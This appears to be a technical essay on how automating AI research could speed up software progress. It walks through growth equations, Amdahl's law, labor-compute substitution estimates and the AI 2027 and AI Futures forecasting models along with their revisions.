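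Growth in effort could well slow in practice. METR assumes that the human workforce grows only 10 percent a year after 2029 and that compute growth gradually slows. Jones argues that US economic growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than 50 years, partly because people became better educated and a growing share of them did research. Such increases can't continue forever, so growth could slow markedly even without any new difficulty in finding ideas. If AI research has also been growing faster than its long-run rate, the old trend overstates how fast progress would be without AI's help.

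A lasting speed-up requires m to keep rising. If m grows at rate h, total effort grows at n + h, and the growth rate of S tends toward (n + h)/β, which is 1 + h/n times the old rate. If human effort and m both double every year, with m starting at 1, total effort quadruples annually and S eventually grows at twice its old rate. Progress is 1.3 trend-years in the first year and 2.0 in the tenth.

Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates a lasting speed-up of this kind. Once AI does all the research, the workforce grows with computing power and model quality instead of with hiring. Davidson's quick best guess is that software progress would be 3.3 times as fast, and overall AI progress 2.1 times as fast. Part of the speed-up comes from better software improving the AI researchers, a feedback loop that the fixed-m calculation leaves out.

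### How a huge multiplier can mean only a few years of progress

In the last example, m reaches 1,024 after ten years. Unaided humans at that frontier would advance about a thousandth as fast as the lab does with AI. Yet S is growing only twice as fast as it did before AI, and the lab has made 19 trend-years of progress in ten years. Most of the thousandfold increase in effort offsets the extra difficulty of work nine years ahead of trend.

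Kokotajlo and Lifland explain a multiplier of 100 as a century's worth of human research happening in a year. If that means 100 years of work by today's workforce, and effort has been doubling every year, the century equals only 6.1 trend-years, because a workforce that kept growing at that rate would supply the same total effort in 6.1 years. They estimate that a fixed human workforce would need 4, then 19, then 95 years to get from each milestone to the next. These times lengthen partly because the estimates allow for diminishing returns.

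METR's simulations also combine large increases in research effort with fairly ordinary growth in software efficiency. In most of them, research effort grows 300- to 3,000-fold from the start of 2026 to 2035, while software efficiency grows 1,000- to 10-million-fold. If software efficiency kept growing at its initial rate of 5-fold a year, it would rise about 2-million-fold over those nine years. So most of the simulations stay near or below the initial trend on average, even though AI automates nearly all of the research in many of them. The added effort largely makes up for the slower growth in human researchers and compute that METR expects.

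Davidson and Houlden estimate the instantaneous speed-up and realised progress separately. They estimate that full automation would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They give about a 60 percent chance of at least three years of overall AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance of at least ten years. Since they attribute half of past progress to software, three years of overall progress means six years of software progress. A one-time eightfold jump in the worked example would bring only 3.2 years of software progress in the first year. Their higher forecasts depend on better software adding to the AI workforce after the initial jump.

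A few trend-years can still be a large change. Davidson and Houlden point out that three years separated GPT-2, a 2019 model that wrote short passages of text, from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT's first model from o3, which could reason through hard problems. At METR's 5-fold annual growth, the 3.46 trend-years in the tenfold example would cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of about 260 in one year.

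Kokotajlo and Lifland note that AI may eventually make discoveries that human civilization never could, which would make the multiplier over unaided humans infinite. They are unsure how to handle this. The multiplier is no longer usable in that case, but trend-years remain finite because they measure the rise in software efficiency against an extrapolated trend, whether or not humans could have kept up with it.

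## From faster labor to more research effort

If AI makes researchers' work k times as fast, research effort usually rises less than k-fold. Suppose coding takes half of researchers' time at an AI lab, and AI makes the coding ten times as fast. Work that took an hour now takes 33 minutes, three for coding and 30 for other tasks, so labor acceleration is 1.8. The lab also has no more chips than before, which leaves less experiment compute for each task its researchers complete. If research effort grows as the 0.6 power of labor, a figure discussed below, it rises only 1.4-fold.

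*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise predicts that research output will rise by less than AI's uplift on human tasks, because labor is only one part of research. Output rises even less when the extra labor comes from additional workers, because they partly duplicate each other's work.

### More, faster and better researchers

If labor is the only input and the parallelization exponent is λ, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies research effort by 30^λ, which is 12.8 at λ = 0.75 and 5.5 at λ = 0.5. The gain is less than 30-fold because researchers duplicate some work and have to keep track of what the others are doing. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) cites Brooks's law from software engineering, which says that communication overhead grows with the square of team size, as the number of pairs does when it rises from 45 among ten people to 4,950 among a hundred.

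Faster workers avoid this loss. A team whose members all work 30 times as fast does in a day what used to take a month, with the same division of labor and amount of duplication. If labor were the only input, research effort would rise 30-fold whatever the value of λ. Multiplying the number of AI workers by their speed and then applying λ to the total therefore gives too low a figure. With 30 times as many workers, each 30 times as fast, and λ = 0.5, this method gives a 30-fold increase, while applying λ only to the number of workers gives a 164-fold increase. Neither figure accounts for experiments, which would seem 30 times slower to the faster workers.

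Better workers are harder to fit into the equation, which usually counts a more skilled researcher as several ordinary ones. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Skill can also reduce the need for other inputs. If a researcher with better taste picks experiments that are twice as informative, research effort can double without more labor or compute.

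λ is hard to estimate on its own from historical data. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75 for the whole economy, but notes that crowding is hard to separate from ideas getting harder to find. For example, a field with λ = 1 and β = 0.8 would grow at the same long-run rate as one with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, because r is 1.25 in both. But if each suddenly had ten times as many workers, progress would initially be 10 times as fast in the first field and 3.2 times as fast in the second. Even a good estimate of r is therefore not enough to forecast the instantaneous speed-up.

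### Tasks that AI does not speed up

The calculation for the lab with faster coding is an example of Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally described how much parallel processing can speed up a computer. If AI makes a share f of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − f + f/s)

As s grows without limit, this approaches 1/(1 − f). Instant coding would make the lab 2 times as fast, only slightly better than the 1.8 times from tenfold faster coding. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies the formula to science in general. If 40 percent of the work becomes 90 times as fast, the total speed-up is 1.65 times, and speeding up that 40 percent further could not raise the total above 1.67.

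In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman uses the law to argue against the AI 2027 forecast. Newman imagines that AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1 percent of the workload, and that AI can't speed up ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1 percent of the work, so AI can speed up progress by a factor of at most 100. The forecast includes progress multipliers of up to 2,000.

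Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the time current tasks take does not limit the speed of the whole process. In their example, implementing experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI does not speed it up, but progress could still more than double if AI chose much better experiments. Amdahl's law assumes that each advance needs a fixed amount of work, but better choices reduce that amount. If one experiment in two produces a useful result instead of one in four, researchers need half as many experiments per result and spend half as much time implementing them.

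This is a good answer to the simplest version of the objection, but it depends on AI having better research taste than people. Newman expects AI to develop that taste well after it can implement experiments, and doubts that better taste could make up for every slow activity. If AI chooses experiments badly, humans would still have to choose them, and running many fast copies of the AI may not help.

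Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gave a different reply in the comments, based on Kokotajlo and Lifland's definition of a "superhuman AI researcher" as AI that can do the best human researcher's job 30 times as fast. If it is at least as good as people at every task that could hold up research, even the slowest human task speeds up 30-fold. Newman agreed that the objection had mostly rested on a misunderstanding of these milestones. Amdahl's law is therefore most useful for the period of partial automation. Once AI can do all of the human work, compute is the main remaining limit, as Greenblatt argued.

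### Benjamin Jones's model of research bottlenecks

Amdahl's law also leaves out what a lab does with the money and staff that automation frees. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes this. (Charles Jones, a different economist, developed the semi-endogenous growth model.) In Benjamin Jones's model, research consists of many tasks, and the rate of progress depends on an average of the output on each:

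[average of (task output)^θ]^(1/θ)

The parameter θ sets how strong the bottlenecks are. At θ = 1, combined output is the ordinary average across tasks, so very high output on some tasks makes up for low output on others. At θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, the average used in Amdahl's law, and the tasks with the lowest output have the most influence.

Suppose θ is −1 and a third of the research budget goes to machines. If those machines became infinitely productive at their current tasks, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. Amdahl's law would give 1.5 if those tasks accounted for a third of the time. The other factor of 1.5 comes from spending the saved money on the human tasks, whose share of the budget would rise from two thirds to all of it. If AI could do only half of the machine tasks, with microscopes and other equipment still needed for the rest, the speed-up would be 1.44.

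Taking over human tasks matters much more. If infinitely productive machines also did a quarter of the tasks that humans now do, progress could be 4 times as fast, and if they did 90 percent, it could be 225 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, no matter how productive it was at them. These are instantaneous speed-ups, and Jones expects the longer-run gains to be smaller wherever ideas are getting harder to find.

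Tadepalli's model of AI research has a similar ceiling. If AI labor is unlimited but humans must still do a share 1 − f of the tasks, research output can rise by at most

(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1−σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more work on one task can replace work on another. It equals 1/(1 − θ) in Jones's notation. At σ = 0 no replacement is possible and the formula becomes Amdahl's limit. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the ceiling is then 10. It rises to 100 at σ = 0.5, about 370 at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 and about 760,000 at 0.83, the top of Tadepalli's range. Automating 90 percent of research could therefore mean almost anything for the maximum speed-up unless σ is known fairly precisely.

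Jones's main evidence for θ = −1 is an earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median θ of about −1. That study compared teams of people with different abilities, so applying it to machines is an extrapolation. Jones also points out that computers now do in a minute regression calculations that would take a lifetime by hand, yet understanding of economics has not advanced nearly as fast. This suggests strong bottlenecks, but the same gap would appear if calculation were just a small part of economics.

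None of these ceilings is permanent, because the automated share can keep rising. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if tasks are automated fast enough. Jones also expects the effect to vary by field. AI could speed up progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, but less in fields that depend on experiments. Research on AI algorithms produces software but also depends on many experiments.

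### Labor and experiment compute

The simplest way to combine labor L with experiment compute C is a Cobb-Douglas function. Leaving out crowding, it is

R = L^α × C^(1−α)

With compute fixed, multiplying labor by k multiplies research effort by k^α. If α = 0.5, ten times the labor gives about 3.2 times the effort. When the extra labor comes from additional workers and there is crowding, the exponent is λα instead.

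The weight α is uncertain. Redwood Research's Mythos estimate converts fourfold labor into 2.15 times the algorithmic progress, which corresponds to an α of about 0.55. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* considers a compute weight of about two thirds, which leaves one third for labor. With that weight, ten times the labor would raise effort only 2.2-fold.

Under Cobb-Douglas, each tenfold increase in labor multiplies effort by the same amount, so enough labor can produce any speed-up on a fixed set of chips. A more general function, with a constant elasticity of substitution, lets this change:

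R = [α × L^ρ + (1 − α) × C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here σ = 1/(1 − ρ) is the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and additional labor can largely replace missing compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and additional labor helps less and less as research effort approaches a limit set by compute. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ = 1. The table gives the increase in research effort when compute is fixed and both inputs start with equal weight.

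| Relationship between labor and compute | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ = 2) | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | no limit |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | no limit |
| Weak complements (σ = 0.83) | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| Strong complements (σ = 0.5) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The results differ by little more than a factor of two for a tenfold increase, but by a factor of more than 100 for a thousandfold increase. Uncertainty about σ therefore matters much more for forecasts of full automation than for estimates of what AI assistants do today.

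Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers weak complements (ρ = −0.2), in which case even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. Forethought also quotes Epoch AI as saying it knows of no good estimate of how complementary experiments and insight are in AI research.

There is a good argument against strong complementarity when C means raw compute. Compute per researcher has grown enormously over the past decade. If labor and compute were strong complements, more compute would by now be nearly useless, but labs keep buying it. The argument is weaker if research depends on the number of experiments near the scale of the best current models. Those models have grown too, so a lab with far more compute may not be able to run many more such experiments.

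AI labor also uses compute that could otherwise run experiments. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If AI workers used half of a lab's experiment compute and α were 0.6, research effort would be 24 percent lower than if they used none. This loss is modest if the AI labor is valuable, but it grows as experiments become more important.

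### What labs' spending implies about substitution

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. They assumed that a company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wants to do, so if compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee should rise by σ percent.

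Their baseline version uses raw research compute and gives σ = 2.58, so compute and labor are strong substitutes. The other version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's models. Its estimate of σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, more researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

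The two versions give different results because chips got cheaper while frontier experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of compute halves, wages stay the same and a lab buys three times as much compute per researcher. The lab then spends a larger share of its budget on the input that became cheaper, as a company does when it can easily substitute one input for another. If its largest models have also grown tenfold, a near-frontier experiment costs five times as much as before, and the lab can afford only 0.3 times as many per researcher. Measured in experiments, the lab spends a larger share on an input that became more expensive, which suggests that it cannot easily replace that input.

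The data cannot settle which version is right. The weakest part is research compute, which Whitfill and Wu had to estimate as a third of training compute for every company and year, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the same ratio throughout makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, which they acknowledge could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so the almost perfect fit is not good evidence for that version. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites.

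Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check. The estimate from the second version stays near or below zero when they leave out 2024, use only DeepMind or calculate the price of compute differently. The baseline estimate is less stable. It falls to 0.89 with the different compute price, which would make compute and labor weak complements. With only data from 2020 onwards, it is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so the recent data do not clearly distinguish substitutes from complements.

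The disagreement depends partly on how well small experiments predict results at large scale. Whitfill and Wu assume that researchers' skill at extrapolating from small experiments stays constant. If AI could learn as much from an experiment a tenth of the size, the same chips could run ten times as many useful experiments, which would relieve the bottleneck even if labor and experiments were perfect complements. An estimate based on human researchers' spending cannot show whether AI will be able to do this.

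### How AI 2027 arrived at a 25-fold multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland had to make all of these adjustments to estimate the multiplier for their superhuman AI researcher. It is 30 times as fast as the best human researcher, and the company runs 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers. That is 900 times the labor before counting the greater skill, but they forecast that algorithmic progress would be 25 times as fast. Their main calculation starts with the existing staff and changes one thing at a time.

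| Change | Multiplier | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone works 30 times as fast | 7 | Informal polls about the value of compute, adjusted by judgment |
| 30 times as many workers | 3 (range 1.5 to 6) | Brainstorming about uses for the extra labor |
| Everyone is as good as the company's best | 2.5 (range 1.25 to 5) | Survey of eight researchers |
| Copies are less diverse than people | 0.25 to 0.95 | Guess |
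| Combined | 26 (range 8 to 139) | Simulation using the ranges above |

Kokotajlo and Lifland reached the sevenfold figure by treating researchers who work 30 times as fast as having a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of work. To estimate how much this would slow research, they started with a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, whose median answer was that they would work at 60 percent of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent because frontier research uses more compute. From that, they calculated that a thirtieth of the compute would leave 22 percent of the speed, and 30 times 22 percent is about 7.

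Their formula for this step gives about 26 percent, so the result should be about 7.8. Reducing the poll's median from 60 to 40 percent changes the result more, since the unreduced median would give 14. A larger Twitter poll, with 185 responses, asked only about having ten times as much compute. The median answer was a speed-up toward the high end of the range from 1.2 to 2, which provides little direct evidence about the effect of having less compute.

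The calculation amounts to a Cobb-Douglas function with a weight of 0.6 on labor speed, the same weight used at the start of this section. If compute and labor are complements, each further cut in compute slows research more than the last, so the estimate of 7 is too high. The poll question also differs from the situation it represents. A researcher with a tenth of the chips can still run a small experiment quickly, but to a researcher working 30 times as fast, a day-long experiment feels like a month, however many chips are available. However, Lifland would raise the estimate to about 10 because AI does not sleep.

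To estimate the effect of skill, Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends, all current or former staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, how much faster research would go at a company if all its researchers were as good as its best ones rather than its median ones. The median answer was 6.25 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland took the square root, 2.5, because real companies already have some of their best people.

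A second calculation gave 24. It used an earlier survey in which five current or former employees of frontier AI companies imagined 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. They estimated that overall AI progress would be about 1.5 to 20 times as fast as it is now, with an average of about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to estimate the speedup in software progress alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for skill. The two results are close, but both depend heavily on that skill factor, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

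A third method listed the separate ways in which such AI could help and multiplied them together, giving 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland set this aside because it felt too high. They had used the same kind of list for AI that automates only coding, which gave 5.8, and settled on 5. The five employees' answers also suggest that multiplying separate benefits exaggerates the total. Their estimates of the individual benefits multiplied to about 14, while their direct estimate of the total was 5. The main calculation could have the same problem, because it also multiplies separately estimated factors.

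Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge the small samples and the guesswork, and they give a range of 8 to 139. The 25-fold figure is best read as informed judgment that the surveys constrain only loosely. Still, it shows how far the adjustments can reduce the raw increase in labor. If skill and diversity are left out, 900 times the labor becomes 21 times the research effort, equivalent to raising labor to the power 0.45.

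### Trammell's ceiling on parallel research

With a fixed λ, adding workers always increases research effort. At λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers produce a thousand times the effort, and a trillion times as many produce a million times the effort. Trammell (2026) considers this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably in several rounds.

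Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, therefore adds a ceiling. Research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the available research inputs or the "parallelization technology" needed to divide, coordinate and recombine the work. If a lab's current methods can use at most 50 times today's effort, supplying 100 times as much has the same effect as supplying a million times as much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a more gradual version, in which researchers divide up the easiest tasks first and λ falls as the number of researchers grows.

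The ceiling exists partly because some steps in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a lab run more experiments at once but do not shorten any one of them, so this limit differs from a shortage of compute. Faster chips would shorten each experiment. The ceiling also exists because researchers need to avoid repeating each other's work and to learn from each other's results. AI agents may be much better at this than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their code and records directly. Trammell expects that moving from human to AI researchers could raise the ceiling a great deal, but only once. At present, copies of the same model tend to share biases, which limits how much additional copies can contribute.

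Better tools can keep raising the ceiling. Trammell gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. What happens after full automation depends on how quickly such tools improve:

- If they improve at least as fast as research inputs grow, the ceiling does not matter and the standard model's prediction holds.
- If they improve more slowly than research inputs but faster than the technology under study, progress can still accelerate without limit, but it takes longer.
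- If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress does not keep accelerating.

We may not be able to tell from past data which case applies. Trammell thinks a lack of research inputs has usually been the tighter limit, so historical growth could fit a constant λ well even if there is a ceiling just above the levels of effort tried so far. In that case, extrapolating that λ to millions of AI researchers would greatly overstate the speed-up.

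Trammell proposes measuring the ceiling by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. Researchers could see when extra agents begin to duplicate work and whether better coordination tools delay that point. The speedrun results might be too optimistic for frontier research, because its training runs now take less than two minutes and agents can go through many rounds of experiments in a day. Tests on large models can take far longer.

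## Ways to combine the two effects in a forecast

A forecaster first converts labor acceleration into extra research effort, allowing for crowding and scarce compute. The forecaster then uses β, which represents rising difficulty, to calculate how much software efficiency the accumulated effort produces.

Suppose AI makes labor ten times as productive at a lab where labor has an exponent of 0.5 and research effort was already doubling every year in a steady state. Research effort rises 3.2-fold, and the lab makes about 2.1 trend-years of progress in the first year. A forecast that ignored diminishing returns to research effort would predict 3.2 trend-years, and one that also ignored the labor exponent would predict ten.

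### The effort needed to close a gap

For forecasts about milestones, it helps to move everything that involves S to one side of the law of motion:

S^(β−1) dS = R dt

Adding this up between two levels of software efficiency, S_A and S_B, gives

total research effort = (S_B^β − S_A^β)/β

The right side depends only on β and the two levels, so getting from one level to the other takes a fixed amount of effort. A lab that supplies effort m times as fast gets there in 1/m of the time.

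With β = 0.5, raising S from 1 to 8 takes 3.66 units of effort. Researchers who supply 0.7 units a year need 5.2 years, and AI that multiplies their effort by 5 cuts this to 1.04 years. The third doubling takes twice as much effort as the first, but the 5.2 years already include that, so lowering the multiplier to account for diminishing returns would count them twice.

Dividing by the multiplier works only if the human-only time assumes constant human effort. If human effort instead starts at 0.7 units a year and doubles annually, humans alone would close the same gap in 2.2 years. Dividing by 5 gives 0.44 years, but the AI-assisted lab would need 0.79 years. The 2.2-year figure relies on a workforce that more than quadruples by the end, and the AI-assisted lab finishes long before it has that many people.

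The multiplier may also rise during the project as AI improves. The lab then finishes when the multiplier, added up over time, equals the human-only time. For example, a multiplier of 4 for half a year and 6 for the next half year does five years of human-only work.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027 used one model to forecast when a "superhuman coder" would arrive and another for the period after that. A superhuman coder does the coding part of AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. Lifland discusses both models in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*.

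For the timelines model, Lifland estimated how much effective compute a superhuman coder would need by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. He assigned the superhuman coder a progress multiplier and interpolated lower multipliers for earlier AI systems. The model then multiplied the usual growth rate of software by the current multiplier. If AI doubled research effort, software efficiency would grow at twice its usual rate for as long as the doubling lasted.

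That is correct only at the start, since a permanent doubling of effort leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged when β is above zero. Lifland now calls the method wrong and gives an extreme example. An AI system that did research a million times as fast as unaided humans would speed up today's research enormously, but it would make very little progress if algorithms were already at the limits of efficiency.

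The mistake can matter even over a few years. Suppose human effort doubles every year, and so does an AI multiplier that starts at 1. A forecaster who multiplies the trend by the AI multiplier would expect a milestone six years away on the existing trend to arrive after 2.4 years, but under the standard equation it takes 3.5 years.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and their collaborators corrected this in the AI Futures Model, published in December 2025. With median parameters, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth in task length kept accelerating, while the new one predicted December 2031. They attribute the five-year difference to four changes.

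| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less effect from AI research assistance before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for growth in task length | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in compute and human labor | 1 year |
| Experiment compute added as an input to research | 1 year |

Diminishing returns account for only part of the first row, and the forecasters do not give them a separate figure. The rest comes from lower multipliers for the AI systems that precede a superhuman coder. In the old model, AI halfway to that milestone in orders of magnitude of effective compute was meant to be halfway there in the logarithm of the multiplier, so if a superhuman coder's multiplier is 5, the halfway AI's would be about 2.2. A bug raised the intermediate multipliers further. Leaving out diminishing returns was the most basic error, but it explains less than two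 of the five years. The total shift is smaller, about 3.25 years, relative to the version of the old model in which task length grew at a steady exponential rate.

### The AI 2027 takeoff model

The takeoff model avoided this problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long a fixed human workforce would need to get from one milestone to the next, then divided that time by the progress multiplier. In the AXRP interview, Lifland defends the division on the grounds that it compares humans and AI at the same stage of diminishing returns.

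Their best-documented calculation concerns the gap between a superhuman AI researcher and a "superintelligent AI researcher". They defined the second as twice as far above the company's best human researcher as that researcher is above the company's median, measured in doublings of the value of a researcher's labor.

Kokotajlo and Lifland started from the point at which AI matches the company's median researcher. They estimated that the field would by then have accumulated about ten years of research at its 2025 pace. They guessed that a fixed human workforce would need five more years to build a superhuman AI researcher, which would bring the total to 15 years and multiply cumulative effort by 1.5.

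They also assumed that each doubling of cumulative effort multiplies the value of AI labor by the same amount. The next gap is twice as large, so cumulative effort has to rise by a factor of 1.5 twice:

15 × 1.5² = 33.75

33.75 − 15 = 18.75

The result is 18.75 years of human-only research, which they round to 19. This calculation already accounts for diminishing returns. If effort is counted from the beginning of the field, when S was negligible, the standard equation makes S^β proportional to cumulative effort. Each time cumulative effort grows by a given percentage, S grows by a constant percentage, and with a fixed workforce each such increase takes more years than the last.

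The progress multiplier is 25 at the start of this gap and 250 at the end. At a constant 25, the 19 human-only years of work would take about nine months. If the multiplier instead rises exponentially as the lab does that work, the gap takes 0.30 years, which matches the median of their simulations. For the next gap, between superintelligent researcher and general superintelligence, the same method reduces 95 human-only years to 0.16 years, also matching their result.

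The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are weak. The answer depends little on the ten years of past research, since using 20 years instead would make it 14 years. It depends much more on the five-year guess, which has an 80 percent range of one to 25 years. Across that range, the formula gives answers from 2.3 to about 390 years. Their 80 percent range for the calendar time between the two milestones is 0.04 to 56 years.

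The guess also isn't based on an explicit model of diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland first judged that humans would take about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, and tried to allow for rising difficulty by intuition. Lifland considers the human-only times the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to estimate them.

### The AI Futures Model

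The new model uses the law of motion directly, so it does not need human-only times. Effective compute determines the share of coding tasks that AI can handle, which follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105 percent. A share above 100 percent has no literal meaning, but the higher ceiling lets AI reach full automation of coding at a finite level of effective compute.

The model then divides human coders and AI among the tasks in the most productive way. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about a third, so the tasks AI does badly limit the total. Coding labor also has a parallelization exponent of 0.5.

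Coding labor and experiment compute together determine experiment throughput, roughly the number of useful experiments the lab can run. They are weak complements, with an elasticity of 0.87. Compute has its own diminishing returns, with an exponent of 0.65.

Research effort is throughput multiplied by research taste. In the December 2025 version, the median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7 and so gets 3.7 times as much from the same experiments. AI taste rises by a fixed number of human standard deviations for each tenfold increase in effective compute. As AI overtakes individual researchers, it replaces them, which raises the average taste.

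Research effort then raises S according to the standard equation. Multiplying S by training compute gives the new level of effective compute, and the cycle repeats. Lifland says the simulation starts in the 2010s so that β can be set from the history of AI progress instead of borrowed from another field.

In this model, faster coding raises research effort much less than better taste does. Lifland estimates that unlimited coding labor would speed up software research roughly 15-fold if compute and taste stayed fixed, but this figure is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 2 to about 200. If it is right, the other parameters imply that ten times the coding labor would multiply research effort by only 1.45, and 100 times would double it. Doubling research taste would also double research effort, and taste has no comparable ceiling close to the human range.

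The model therefore produces a slow buildup while AI mainly automates coding, and a possible fast phase once AI has good taste. With Lifland's December 2025 parameters, the median date for an Automated Coder was late 2030. This milestone is when a company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Superintelligence followed within a year in 26 percent of simulations and within three years in 43 percent.

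Both forecasters adjusted the model's output. Lifland pushed his median for the Automated Coder back to mid-2032 to allow for possible model errors and data shortages. Kokotajlo moved his from 2029 to 2030. Both expected a faster takeoff than the model implied, partly because it leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the rest of the economy.

### Changes to the model in 2026

Within months, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

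In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made a larger change to the method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers, instead of task length, because nobody knew what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder. Their simple version extrapolates the uplift minus 1, which is the part of an engineer's speed that AI adds. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the added part doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On these estimates, the added part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

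The August version also delayed the effect of software improvements until a new model had been trained, as happens in a real lab. Earlier versions had let a new algorithm improve the AI researchers at once. The delay made takeoff somewhat slower. In the other direction, early results from a test of research taste led Lifland to raise the estimates of how fast AI taste improves and how far the best researchers exceed the median.

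In November, the model's forecasts fell well short of estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the group, the model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November.

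A 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress requires much more than 1.7-fold labor acceleration. Under the conversions Redwood Research used for its estimate about Anthropic's Mythos model, that speed-up would take about 3.7-fold labor acceleration without extra experiment compute.

Lifland and colleagues kept the model but discarded the simulations that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. The model no longer requires this researcher to be 30 times as fast as a human. The date is later if the simulations must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, because this rules out many of those with the steepest growth. Taking other methods into account, all the forecasters now expect this milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

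These filtered results deserve less confidence than the original ones. They come from a small tail of the simulations, where several parameters may have unusual values at once, and Lifland and colleagues could not determine why the model had been wrong. The estimate used for filtering is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

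### Thomas Kwa's eight-parameter model

A model with 33 parameters can hide which assumptions drive its forecasts. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR found that one parameter of the AI Futures Model, which governs whether growth in task length accelerates, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's simpler model leaves out task length and research taste:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

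L is human labor, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ are the returns to labor and compute. Humans work only on the remaining tasks, so the labor available for each is L/(1 − f). At f = 0.5, every remaining task gets twice as many people. Kwa treats automated tasks as so fast that they never limit the pace of research, which makes this a version of Amdahl's law.

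The automated share depends on effective compute:

f = 1/(1 + (E/(C × S))^v)

Here E is the effective compute at which AI automates half of the tasks, and v determines how quickly automation spreads. The share of automated tasks approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. Kwa drew the parameters from the following ranges, which he describes as educated guesses.

| Quantity | Assumption |
|---|---|
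| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25 to 50 percent |
| Rise in effective compute that takes automation from 50 to 73 percent | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Labor's share of the returns, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
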